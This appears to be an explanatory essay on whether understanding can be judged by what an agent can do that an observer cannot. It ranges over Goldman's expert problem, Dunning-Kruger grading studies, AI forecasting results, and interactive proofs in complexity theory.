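# Can understanding be tested by what an agent can answer or do that an observer cannot?

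## What does the criterion claim, and what counts as understanding more?

People often have to judge whether someone else understands a subject better than they do, as patients do with doctors and drivers do with mechanics. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes that passage as an early statement of a problem that is still open in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge: how should laypeople decide which experts to believe?

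People often conclude that someone knows a subject better than they do when that person can do things in it that they cannot. Under the general criterion, an agent (a person, or a system such as an AI model) understands a domain better than an observer if it reliably answers questions or performs tasks in that domain that the observer cannot. A domain is a bounded set of questions and tasks, such as those involving the faults of one model of car.

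A driver's car will not start on cold mornings. A mechanic listens to the engine turning over slowly, says the battery is too weak, and replaces it. The car starts at the next frost. The driver could not have done this, so if the mechanic does this sort of thing reliably, by the criterion the mechanic understands the car's faults better than the driver does. "Reliably" rules out lucky guesses. "Cannot" has to mean something like "cannot with the information and methods the driver has now", since the driver might well learn to do the same with a manual and a free month.

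### Three claims in one

People who use the criterion usually rely on three claims at once.

- Sufficiency: if an agent reliably succeeds in a domain where the observer cannot, the agent understands that domain better.
- Necessity: if an agent understands a domain better than the observer, there is some question or task in it at which the agent would succeed and the observer would not.
- Recognition: the observer can tell that the agent's success is real.

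As worded, the criterion claims only that being able to answer or do something an observer cannot is sufficient for understanding more than the observer. An observer who thinks "he has shown me nothing I couldn't do, so he knows no more than I do" is assuming that this ability is also necessary. And nobody can apply the criterion without recognizing when an agent has shown such an ability.

Any of the three can fail while the others hold. An apprentice might read a fault code off a scanner and find the matching part in a table, with no idea what the part does. The driver can see that the repair works, yet sufficiency looks doubtful. John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment presents a similar case, in which a man answers in Chinese by following a rulebook. Necessity fails if the domain is too easy, because the driver will match the mechanic on every question if the questions cover only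 refuelling and tyre pressures. Recognition fails if the mechanic replaces the alternator along with the battery. The car starts, but it would have started with the old alternator, and the driver cannot tell whether the second repair was needed. The criterion may then be true but of no use to the driver.

### Knowing the answer and understanding it

Suppose the mechanic now tells the driver that the weak battery was to blame. The driver knows the cause and can repeat it to a neighbour, but hardly anyone would say that the driver now understands the fault as the mechanic does. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, cites a similar standard case, in which a child learns from someone else that faulty wiring caused a fire but cannot explain how faulty wiring causes fires.

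Wei also builds a formal logic for comparing how well agents understand something. It gives each agent a level of understanding for a given statement. Level 1 is a minimal grasp of an explanation, level 2 is ordinary understanding, a typical scientist's understanding is at some higher level, and ideal understanding is the limit that meets every finite level. One agent understands why the statement is true better than another does if the first has a higher level and the second at least knows that the statement is true. For "the battery is too weak to start the car in the cold", the mechanic might be at level 2 and the driver, who has just heard it, at level 0.

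Wei's comparison is narrower than the criterion because it requires the weaker party to already know the statement. Before the mechanic spoke, the driver did not know that the battery was weak, so the logic would not rank the two of them on that statement. The criterion is meant for this situation, in which one party lacks the answer.

### Understanding as a cluster of abilities

Many philosophers say that the driver, even after being told the cause, still lacks certain abilities, but they disagree about which ones matter most.

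James Woodward's work on causal explanation suggests asking what would happen if things were different. The mechanic can say that the car would have started after a night in a heated garage, that jump leads from a healthy battery would start it now, and that new spark plugs would not help. The driver knows only one fact and could answer these questions only by collecting more facts one at a time. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, place Woodward among the causal accounts, according to which understanding an outcome means grasping the factors it depends on.

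Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is so requires control over the relation between a fact and the reason for it. A person with that control can use the explanation, for instance by applying it to a case nobody has described to them. A mechanic knows where to look when a motorcycle turns over sluggishly in January, but a driver who has only been told why a car does this may not.

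Henk de Regt developed a related view for science. He opposed a position that *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) attributes to Carl Hempel, that understanding is only a psychological by-product of scientific work and not a concern of philosophy. De Regt separates the feeling of understanding from the understanding of a phenomenon, and *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) reports his view that scientists understand a phenomenon when they explain it with an intelligible theory. According to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can reason about its consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. The mechanic does something similar when predicting, without calculating any currents, that the car will start more slowly after a colder night. The driver may leave the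 garage with a strong feeling that everything is now clear, but on de Regt's account that feeling does very little to show that the driver understands.

*Technological Understanding* (2025) stresses that intelligibility in this sense depends on the skills of whoever uses the theory. A theory need not be true to be intelligible, at least on the reading in *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024). So a mechanic who pictures electric current as water in a pipe could still understand the starting circuit, provided the picture lets him reason to the right expectations.

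Research on artificial intelligence offers a more testable list. Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues (2016), in *About Understanding*, propose probing an agent's understanding of a phenomenon through four abilities: to predict it, achieve goals with respect to it, explain it and re-create it. They rank these by the strength of the evidence each provides. Prediction is the crudest, because it often requires only correlations. The driver, having noticed that trouble comes with frost, can forecast tomorrow's trouble from the weather report. Achieving goals takes some knowledge of causes, but a trick is sometimes enough. A driver who has learned to park on a slope and start the car by letting it roll will get to work on time without being able to explain why this helps. To explain the fault, the agent must identify the parts and relations responsible for it. Re-creation, which Thórisson and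 colleagues think is perhaps the strongest evidence, means producing a model with all the features that make the phenomenon what it is. The mechanic might wire up a starter on a bench, chill the battery and get the same sluggish turning.

Bieger and Thórisson's *Evaluating Understanding* turns these abilities into tests. For prediction, the examiner gives the values of some variables at certain times and asks for others. Questions that run from causes to effects call for deduction, and an agent that understands the system and knows all the relevant causes should get them right. Even full understanding usually cannot guarantee a right answer to questions that run from effects back to causes, because several causes can produce the same effect. For example, corroded terminals and a weak battery can both make an engine turn slowly, and a mechanic who understands the circuit perfectly will sometimes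 name the wrong one first. Anyone who treats right answers as necessary for understanding has to allow for this, so Bieger and Thórisson advise examiners to choose questions whose given information narrows the answer to one value.

### Understanding as a state that abilities indicate

It would be natural to read the four abilities as a definition of understanding. Thórisson and colleagues reject that reading. In their theory an agent's understanding depends on its models of the phenomenon: how many of the relevant elements they include, and how accurately. Bieger and Thórisson call understanding "an internal property", which is why they find it hard to evaluate. The abilities are signs of it. (The stress on accuracy also puts this theory at odds with de Regt, since the mechanic's water pipes are not an accurate model of anything in the car.)

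On this view, success is evidence of understanding, not a guarantee of it, and the evidence is only as strong as the case against other explanations of the success. Bieger and Thórisson think an agent without understanding could pass some of the four kinds of test but would be unlikely to pass them all. They do not quantify "unlikely", and they support the claim with an argument about what each test requires, not with an experiment. The claim is plausible enough for the mechanic, because few other explanations remain when someone can predict the fault, fix it, explain it and recreate it on a bench.

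Queloz and Beckmann argue that the inference is much less safe for large language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next. In people, one ability is a fair sign of the rest. A mechanic who explains a fault well can usually also predict and repair well. In a language model, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. Shallow mechanisms can produce a good answer, and the model can give a poor answer despite having a sound procedure if other mechanisms outweigh it. Queloz and Beckmann therefore treat a claim that something understands as a claim about its internal organisation.

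Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the point with an experiment on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under the right ribs, and had the model complete a sentence about which other symptom to ask about. It proposed visual disturbances, which is the right answer if one suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The model could have given this answer simply because certain words often occur together, so the researchers traced its computation. They found an internal representation of preeclampsia between the symptoms and the answer. When they suppressed it, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann claim that this supports only local trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case, though this is a kind of evidence that drivers have never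 had about their mechanics.

The two views are closer than they first appear. Queloz and Beckmann count internal organisation as sound partly because, if it controlled the output, the output would reliably be correct. They therefore identify the inner state partly by the performance it would support. The remaining dispute is whether observed success is enough, or whether the same kind of success could come from a state that would lead the agent to fail on the next case.

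A further disagreement concerns consciousness. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, define functional understanding of a task as performing it at least as well as a human expert. Conscious understanding also requires subjective experience. On the functional definition, the criterion is sufficient almost by definition, but only for an agent that reaches expert level, since outperforming an ignorant observer would not qualify. On the conscious definition, right answers alone could not settle whether a system understands. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes using information appropriately across tasks from understanding as humans experience it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the debate about machine understanding to differing assumptions about what understanding requires rather than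 to disagreement over evidence. The criterion could work only if understanding is defined without reference to experience.

### Better than others, and good enough

Goldman's later account of expertise comes very close to the criterion. He proposes that an expert in a domain is someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks in it that they could not manage on their own. The expert helps by passing on special knowledge or skill. Expertise in this sense does not depend on reputation, so a mechanic who moved to town yesterday can be an expert before anyone there has heard of him.

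This is a definition by ability, and Goldman then asks what in the expert's head grounds that ability. He answers in *Experts* that the expert holds more true beliefs, or fewer false ones, about the domain than the vast majority of people, and has the skill to apply these true beliefs to new questions.

But Goldman does not think that knowing more than others is enough to make someone an expert. Suppose most people have many false beliefs about a subject, and Jones avoids a few of their errors. Jones does better than they do but is still not an expert. Goldman therefore adds an absolute threshold, requiring an expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs about the subject, and admits that where the threshold lies is very vague.

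The criterion is purely comparative. When applied correctly, it shows an observer that the agent understands more, but not how much more or whether the agent understands enough to be trusted with a given job. For example, a driver who knows that engines need oil may understand engines better than a passenger who doesn't, even though neither knows enough to work on a gearbox.

### When neither agent understands more

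The mechanic has done better in every comparison so far. Suppose, though, that the driver has taken the same car over a mountain pass every winter for twenty years. She can feel the tyres begin to slip and knows what the car will do on an icy bend. The mechanic, who drives to work on flat roads, can do neither. Thórisson and colleagues distinguish the relations among the parts of a phenomenon from the relations that connect it to other things. An agent can have accurate models of one kind and poor models of the other. The mechanic knows how the battery, starter and engine affect one another, and the driver knows how the car behaves with ice, gradients and other traffic.

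Applied to "cars", the criterion now gives an absurd result. Suppose the domain contains ten tasks, of which the mechanic can reliably do seven and the driver six, with four in common. The mechanic understands cars better because he can do three tasks the driver cannot, but the driver also understands cars better because he can do two tasks the mechanic cannot. Both cannot be true, because "understands better" is a strict comparison. In Wei's logic, it is a theorem that if one agent understands something better than another, the reverse does not hold.

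One way to remove the contradiction is to say that the agent understands the domain better only if it can do everything the observer can and something more. This leaves many pairs unranked, including the mechanic and the driver in their understanding of cars.

Counting tasks doesn't settle who understands more, because the count depends on how the tasks are divided. Suppose that driving on ice is one of the driver's two special tasks, and we split it into climbing, descending and cornering. The driver's total rises from six to eight, passing the mechanic's seven, though neither has learned anything. Weighting the tasks by importance would avoid this, but the ranking would then reflect the purposes of whoever chose the weights.

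The better course is to name a narrower domain. Wei compares understanding only on the same statement, never globally. When two agents both know a statement to be true, their levels of understanding it can always be ranked or tied. Only when a domain contains many statements can each agent understand some of them better than the other does. The mechanic understands the car's starting faults better, and the driver understands its behaviour on ice better, but neither comparison shows who understands cars better overall. The observer also has to fix the domain before looking at the results, because choosing it afterwards can make either agent win.

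## How can an observer recognise a right answer it could not have found?

To use the criterion, an observer has to recognise successes it could not have produced. In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates argues that this is impossible. Critias has defined temperance as a knowledge of knowledge, which lets a person see what he and others know and do not know. Socrates then considers, in four steps, how someone with only this general knowledge would judge a man who claims to be a doctor.

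1. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge by its subject, which is health and disease.
2. So anyone who wants to test a doctor must test him on health and disease, by finding out whether what he says is true and what he does is right.
3. Nobody can find that out without the medical art.
4. So only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

Socrates puts step 3 as a question, and Critias agrees at once. The step depends on a large unstated premise, that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. This is plausible for some answers, since a person who does not know how a word is spelt will be poor at marking someone else's spelling of it. But it is plainly false for others. The driver could not have found the weak battery, but anyone can hear an engine start. Some mathematical proofs also let a weaker party check a claim it could never have reached. So the argument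 fails as a general proof, but it still applies wherever step 3 is true.

### Hardwig's blind trust and Goldman's reply

The philosopher John Hardwig came close to Socrates' conclusion in two papers of 1985 and 1991. As Goldman reports him, Hardwig thinks a layperson relies on an expert blindly. The layperson usually lacks some of the facts from which the expert reasons, cannot judge how well those facts support the conclusion, and has not heard most of the objections. Hardwig thinks laypeople can still get knowledge this way. But in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), Levy reads him as holding that those who trust the right expert are simply lucky, since they had no good reason to pick that one.

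Goldman replies that the driver may lack the mechanic's reasons for thinking that the battery is weak but still have reasons for thinking that the mechanic has good ones. These can come from facts about the mechanic. In Goldman's example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You now have an excellent reason to ignore him, even if you know nothing about cars.

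Goldman thinks the best reasons of this kind may come from a track record, an agent's past answers compared with what later proved true. A novice can check some of those answers because a statement whose truth the novice cannot determine at one time or place may be one the novice can determine at another. Goldman calls the statement esoteric for the novice in the first case and exoteric in the second. Without this change, using a track record would be circular, since the novice would already have to know the right answers to score the agent's.

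Alvin Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. For ordinary people in the year 2000 the statement is esoteric, meaning that they can only guess whether it is true. On the day, anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. If someone keeps making statements like this long before other people can check them, and they keep turning out true, a novice can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without finding out what it is or becoming an astronomer.

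Repairs and cures work the same way. The claim "a new battery will fix it" is esoteric for the driver before the repair and becomes exoteric after the next frost, when the driver can see whether the car starts. Goldman adds that many such questions have too many possible answers for luck to be a serious explanation of a right one. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first planned a moon landing had no short list of options. Once novices have verified a few experts, they can place some trust in people those experts trained or vouch for.

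Goldman doesn't claim that this solves every case. A juror who hears two opposing expert witnesses cannot leave the court to look up how often each has been right.

### Does it take expertise to read the evidence?

Levy objects that applying Goldman's tests takes expertise. Besides track records, Goldman lists the arguments that experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, and signs of bias. Levy accepts that these tests separate better experts from worse ones and that people use them, but he denies that they can help someone who has no idea whom to trust.

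Goldman suggests that if one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Levy answers that a well-prepared industry spokesman will out-argue a genuine expert who is not a practised debater, and that a novice would have to know the subject to judge the rebuttals. Goldman himself warns that polish can mislead. Levy raises a similar objection to relying on agreement among experts, because a novice would have to know the field to tell whether its members reached their views independently. He therefore thinks people use these tests to extend the trust they already have to new people and claims, which works only if that trust was well placed.

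Levy's objection looks right about debating performances. It has less force against a record of exoteric successes, because nobody needs training to hear an engine start. But it still partly applies. To learn anything from her own recovery, a patient has to know how often people recover from that illness without treatment. Goldman allows for this in passing when he says the treated system should return to normal faster than untreated ones do. She also has to know how the doctor's other patients fared, and she will normally depend on someone else to have kept count.

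The patient therefore needs a base rate and an honest record. Neither is medical knowledge, so step 3 of Socrates' argument still fails. However, a patient who trusts a dishonest record-keeper will end up trusting the wrong doctor, and she can't detect this by studying the record more closely.

### What ten right answers prove

Suppose that 1% of the people who claim a certain skill really have it. On yes-or-no questions a skilled person is right 90% of the time, and everyone else guesses and is right 50% of the time. An observer picks one claimant, asks ten questions, and later learns that all ten answers were right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claimant is skilled are the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the claimant is skilled:

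- Old odds: 1 to 99.
- Each right answer: 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.
- Ten right answers: 1.8^10 ≈ 357.
- New odds: 357 to 99, or about 3.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 78%.

Five right answers would have raised the probability only to 16%, and fifteen to almost 99%. A mistake lowers the probability sharply, because a guesser is five times as likely as a skilled person to get a given question wrong. Nine right answers out of ten therefore leave it at 29%.

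The arithmetic also shows why Goldman emphasises questions with many possible answers. If only one medicine in 10,000 works, a guesser picks it with probability 0.0001. If a skilled doctor picks it 90% of the time, one correct pick multiplies the odds that a doctor is skilled by 9,000, which raises the probability from 1% to about 99%. But if half of all patients get better whatever they take, an observer who sees only a recovery learns very little. The skilled doctor's patients recover 95% of the time and the guesser's 50%, so one recovery multiplies the odds by only 1.9. The difference comes entirely from the recovery rate without the right medicine, which the patient may never have thought to ask about.

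Selection can mislead an observer even more. Suppose 1,000 people answer the ten questions by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so on average about one of them will. An observer who meets only that person and does the calculation above will be 78% sure that the person has the skill, even though they were guessing.

Having many competitors does not by itself make the observer's estimate wrong. If 10 of the 1,000 were skilled and 990 guessed, about 3.5 skilled people and one guesser would finish with perfect scores, on average, so 78% would again be the correct probability that a perfect scorer was skilled. The observer of the coin-tossers went wrong by assuming that 1% had the skill when none did.

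An observer can also be misled by not seeing an agent's failures. For example, a single claimant with the same 1% chance of being skilled might make 1,000 separate runs of ten predictions under different names and show the observer one perfect run. A skilled person would almost certainly have a perfect run to show, but a guesser would also have one about 62% of the time. The perfect run therefore multiplies the odds that the claimant is skilled by only 1.6, which raises the probability from 1% to 1.6%.

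To guard against lucky guesses, the observer can, where possible, choose the agent first, then ask it ten new yes-or-no questions and count every answer. A coin-tosser who was lucky the first time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

### When the judge is weak

Track records help only when the observer can eventually check the answers. If it never can, it has to judge the answer on its merits, and in that case some evidence suggests that Socrates was right.

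Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question test of English grammar. Four to six weeks later they invited back the 17 students who had done worst and the 19 who had done best. Each student received five tests that classmates had completed and had to say how many questions each classmate had got right. The students knew that the five tests had been chosen to reflect the full range of scores.

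The grades given by the best students had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the worst students. Over the five tests, the worst students' grading errors added up to 17.4 questions, or about three and a half per test, compared with 9.2 for the best students.

Kruger and Dunning then showed the students their own tests again and asked how they had done compared with their classmates. The best students raised their estimate from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their true position at the 89th. The worst students, who had scored at about the 10th percentile, put themselves at about the 61st before grading and at about the 65th after seeing work that was mostly better than their own. That change was not statistically significant. An observer in this position thinks that nobody has shown him anything he couldn't do, rather than that he can't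 tell whether someone else knows more than he does.

Dunning (2011) argues in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* that people judge whether a sentence is grammatical using the same knowledge they would need to write a grammatical one. Those who lack it therefore make mistakes and also fail to see when others have chosen better. A grader who does not know a rule can only compare a student's answer with what looks right to him, so he marks a correct answer as an error if he would have got it wrong himself. Dunning limits the claim to "many life domains", and it fits grammar much better than car repair, where a driver who could not have diagnosed the fault can still tell that a diagnosis was wrong when the car won't run.

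He also cites a study of medical students who watched videotapes of other students interviewing patients. The best performers then rated their own interviews higher, closer to their supervisors' assessments. The worst performers did not change their ratings.

The better-known finding of this research, that poor performers overrate themselves, has drawn heavy statistical criticism. Fortune (2023) criticises the use of percentiles. In one of the 1999 tests, the lowest-scoring students thought they had beaten 62% of the others, but students in the bottom quarter can on average beat only 12.5%, so the gap is bound to look large. The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) says the pattern appears even in random data. If every student named a percentile at random, the average guess in each group would be 50. The bottom quarter would then seem to overrate themselves by 37.5 points, and the top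 quarter would seem to underrate themselves by the same amount.

Dunning has answered that a test's unreliability can be estimated and corrected for, and that doing so made very little difference to students' overestimates on a college exam. He says poor performers also overestimate how many questions they got right. Other critics hold that noise combined with a general tendency to guess high on easy tasks explains the results. They showed that the pattern reversed on tasks people found hard, where the best performers misjudged their rank the most. Dunning replies that they used mostly trivia questions, on which people often know that they don't know the answer.

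The grading result does not depend on that dispute. It compares the grades students gave with the scores other people had earned, so random guesses about oneself cannot produce it. But the study was small, with 36 students each grading five tests in one subject, and the difference in correlations only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance. Even the weakest judges did better than Socrates allowed. Their grades had a correlation of 0.37 with the actual scores, well above zero, so they could tell good tests from bad ones to some extent.

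In a later review, *On Identifying Human Capital*, Dunning (2015) argues more broadly that most people fail to recognise genius and superior ideas in others because most people who judge expertise have flawed expertise themselves. He extends this to groups, where pooling opinions misleads when too few members can pick out the best idea. The grammar study supports only part of this argument, because its judges were marking other undergraduates and it did not test whether they could recognise genius.

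Dunning described a related finding in an October 2025 talk, which appears in Patton and Dunning's *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026). His group took scientific headlines, such as the claim that pure alcohol contains more calories than fat, and wrote the reverse of each. One set of people judged whether the originals were true, and another judged the reversals. If people had no bias, the shares who answered "true" to a headline and to its opposite would average 50%, but for most items the average was well above that. People who knew more science were somewhat better at spotting true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. So an observer who knows little may overlook a better answer and is also likely to accept a bad one.

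### Forecasting as a live case

Forecasting contests come close to the conditions that Goldman's reply needs. A question about the price of oil in September is esoteric in May, but anyone can look up the answer in September. The organisers fix the questions in advance and record every forecast, which they can do without being good forecasters themselves.

Forecasts are usually probabilities, and an observer cannot tell from a single outcome whether a probability was right. Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 90% while another always says 60%. Each forecast is scored by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, so an observer who judged by one question would choose the first 70% of the time. Over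 many questions, though, the second forecaster does better, with an average score of 0.22 against 0.25.

Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, launched the FutureEval benchmark in February 2026 to compare AI systems with people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. This guards against a system having seen the answers in its training data. Humans were still ahead at the launch. Metaculus projected that AI systems could overtake its general community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. Metaculus found that the professionals still beat the bots in a tournament from January to April 2026.

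An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that two AI systems took the top places. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude to the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and the forecasters who stayed closest to the truth for longest won the most points. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

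The Hindustan Times gives the placings but no margin of victory, and the winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants has probably had some luck. In Metaculus' January tournament, the top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide on average, so the first bot may not really have been better than the tenth. Liang's bot was also leading a second, AI-only competition at the time of the report, which counts in his favour because it is roughly like testing the bot on ten new questions.

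The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the Cup covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares results like these to exhibition matches, though its author works with the AI company Preseen and had an interest in making more of them. The same essay reports stronger evidence from July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench, meaning that the test found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. It is fair to conclude that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good people on short-range questions, and better than most observers who read about them.

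Betting profits are a more spectacular record but a less informative one. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. The Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The money grew about 55,000 times, or nearly sixteen doublings. A gambler who staked everything on even bets would need sixteen wins in a row, which a guesser manages about once in 65,000 attempts. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of users, according to Hürriyet Daily News, so if enough of them bet that recklessly, a few would get rich by luck alone. Very few people bet that way, and a profit built up from hundreds of small bets would be strong evidence of skill, but the size of the fortune doesn't show how it was made. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* accepts the developer's claim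 and another company's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%, though it grants that the second could be luck.

A good record is also evidence of reliability only on the kind of question it includes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* holds that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election. Governments and companies often want answers to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts the blog's author consulted thought AI systems were still behind the best humans on conditional questions.

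Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because the organisers learn nothing about them if the condition never comes true. Questions about cause are even harder to score. If the Democrats win and the market crashes, everyone can see both events, but nobody can see what the market would have done had they lost. That part of the answer remains esoteric for everyone. Anyone who trusts a forecaster's answer to it because of a good record on elections and oil prices is assuming that the skill carries over.

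## How much can a weak checker verify about a stronger agent?

An observer can score a forecast only after the event, but can check some other answers immediately, without knowing anything about who gave them. Suppose an agent claims that 8,633 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. An observer who tried dividing it by each prime in turn would fail 23 times before reaching 89. If the agent provides 89 and 97, the observer can confirm the claim with one multiplication.

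The gap widens as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² steps. As Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the number of steps in the fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of n, which eventually exceeds n² and every other fixed power of n. Likewise, filling in a Sudoku grid may take an hour, but checking it only means confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once.

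Computer scientists call a method efficient, or "polynomial-time", if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution, however hard the solution is to find. Factoring is in NP, and so is Sudoku on grids of any size. Nobody has proved that NP contains problems outside P, but nearly all researchers assume that it does. If it did not, Aaronson says, it would be as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. When applied to puzzles, Socrates' premise that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it comes close to the claim that P and NP are the same.

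An agent can prove that a big Sudoku has a solution by handing over the filled-in grid, but this method doesn't work if the agent claims that no solution exists. The agent may have tried every possibility, and the observer cannot repeat that work. Most researchers doubt that claims of this kind always have the short written proofs that NP requires.

### Asking questions with known answers

A colour-blind man has two balls that look exactly alike to him. A friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He can test this without learning to see the colours:

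1. He holds up the balls, one in each hand, and then puts them behind his back.
2. He tosses a coin where the friend cannot see it. On heads he swaps the balls, and on tails he leaves them.
3. He holds them up again and asks whether he swapped them.
4. He repeats this 20 times.

If the balls differ in colour, the friend will be right every time, but if they are the same, the friend can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Even if the man first thought there was only a 1% chance that the friend could tell the balls apart, 20 right answers would raise the odds that the friend can to more than 10,000 to 1.

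Goldman's novice had to wait until 2130 to check the prediction of an eclipse that year. The colour-blind man sets the right answer to each question himself by tossing the coin, so he knows it before he asks, even though he could not have answered in the friend's place. Arora and Barak (2007) make the same point in *Computational Complexity* with a taste test, in which a woman who claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi has to identify them correctly in 50 random trials.

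The test shows only that the balls differ in some way the friend can detect. If one had a small scratch, the friend would pass even if both were red. To conclude that the balls differ in colour, the man has to rule out scratches and anything else that might let the friend tell them apart.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, turned this kind of exchange into mathematics. They compared ordinary proofs to those that a mathematician can write in a book, and their new ones to those a lecturer can explain in class, where students ask questions. An interactive proof has a prover, which may be as powerful as we like, and a verifier, which must work in polynomial time. It has to meet two conditions, which Arora and Barak state as follows:

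- Completeness: if the statement is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept it with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with probability above 1/3.

The exact fractions hardly matter, because the verifier can repeat the exchange many times and go with the majority. But the verifier does need to toss coins. Otherwise the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation for the verifier to check. Arora and Barak prove that questioning without coin tosses adds nothing to NP.

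### Showing that two graphs are different

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. An agent can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming, which the observer then checks line by line.

Showing that two graphs are not isomorphic is harder. Checking every renaming means trying only 24 for four points, but more than 3.6 million for ten, and for Aaronson's example of 10,000 points a full list would not fit in the observable universe. Sometimes a simple difference is enough. Four points joined in a chain cannot be isomorphic to a star, in which one point is joined to the three others, because no point in the chain has three lines. But nobody has proved that every pair of non-isomorphic graphs has a difference that a verifier could check efficiently.

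In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson got around this with a method that closely resembles the test with the balls. Call the two graphs G and H.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. It renames the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with its coin.

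If G is the chain and H the star, the prover only has to look for a point with three lines. Large graphs may take much more computation, but a powerful enough prover will always succeed, because the new graph is isomorphic to only one of the two. If G and H are isomorphic, however, a random renaming of G looks exactly like a random renaming of H, so the graph the prover receives gives no information about the coin flip. Even a prover with unlimited computing power has to guess, and it passes all 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million.

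The prover only needs to be able to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic, so it does not need unlimited power. In 2016 László Babai published a method for this that is far faster than trying every renaming, though still not polynomial-time, and existing programs can handle most graphs that come up in practice. The protocol matters mainly because it shows that a verifier can check a claim for which nobody knows a short written proof.

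It also gives the verifier a reason to think that the prover can do something the verifier cannot, which is what the criterion requires. The evidence is strong but covers only this pair of graphs. A prover that has noticed one feature distinguishing the two graphs will pass every round, but it may be unable to tell the next pair apart.

Soundness also depends on the verifier keeping its coin flips secret, which it cannot confirm by calculation. As Aaronson points out, a prover who could see the flips would pass every round even if the graphs were isomorphic. The Turing test has a similar weakness, since a machine could pass by secretly consulting a person.

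### How far this can go

In 1987 it seemed that interactive proofs might not be able to prove much more than written ones. *Lecture Notes 22*, a Boston University handout, records how quickly that changed in late 1989. On 27 November, Noam Nisan showed that a verifier could check answers to a very hard class of counting problems by questioning more than one prover. On 13 December, he and three colleagues showed that one prover was enough. On 26 December, Adi Shamir proved that the problems whose answers a single prover can prove to a verifier are exactly those solvable in polynomial space. He published the result in *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990).

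Shamir proved that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The computer may take exponentially long, since it can reuse memory.

PSPACE includes some problems that seem far too hard for a weak observer to solve, such as whether a player can force a win from a given position in Hex or Reversi on boards of any size. Someone who loses to a strong Hex player learns that the player is better than he is, but not whether his starting position was hopeless. If it was, an interactive proof could make him almost certain of it, even if he can't play Hex well. An agent can also use such a proof to show that a large Sudoku has no solution.

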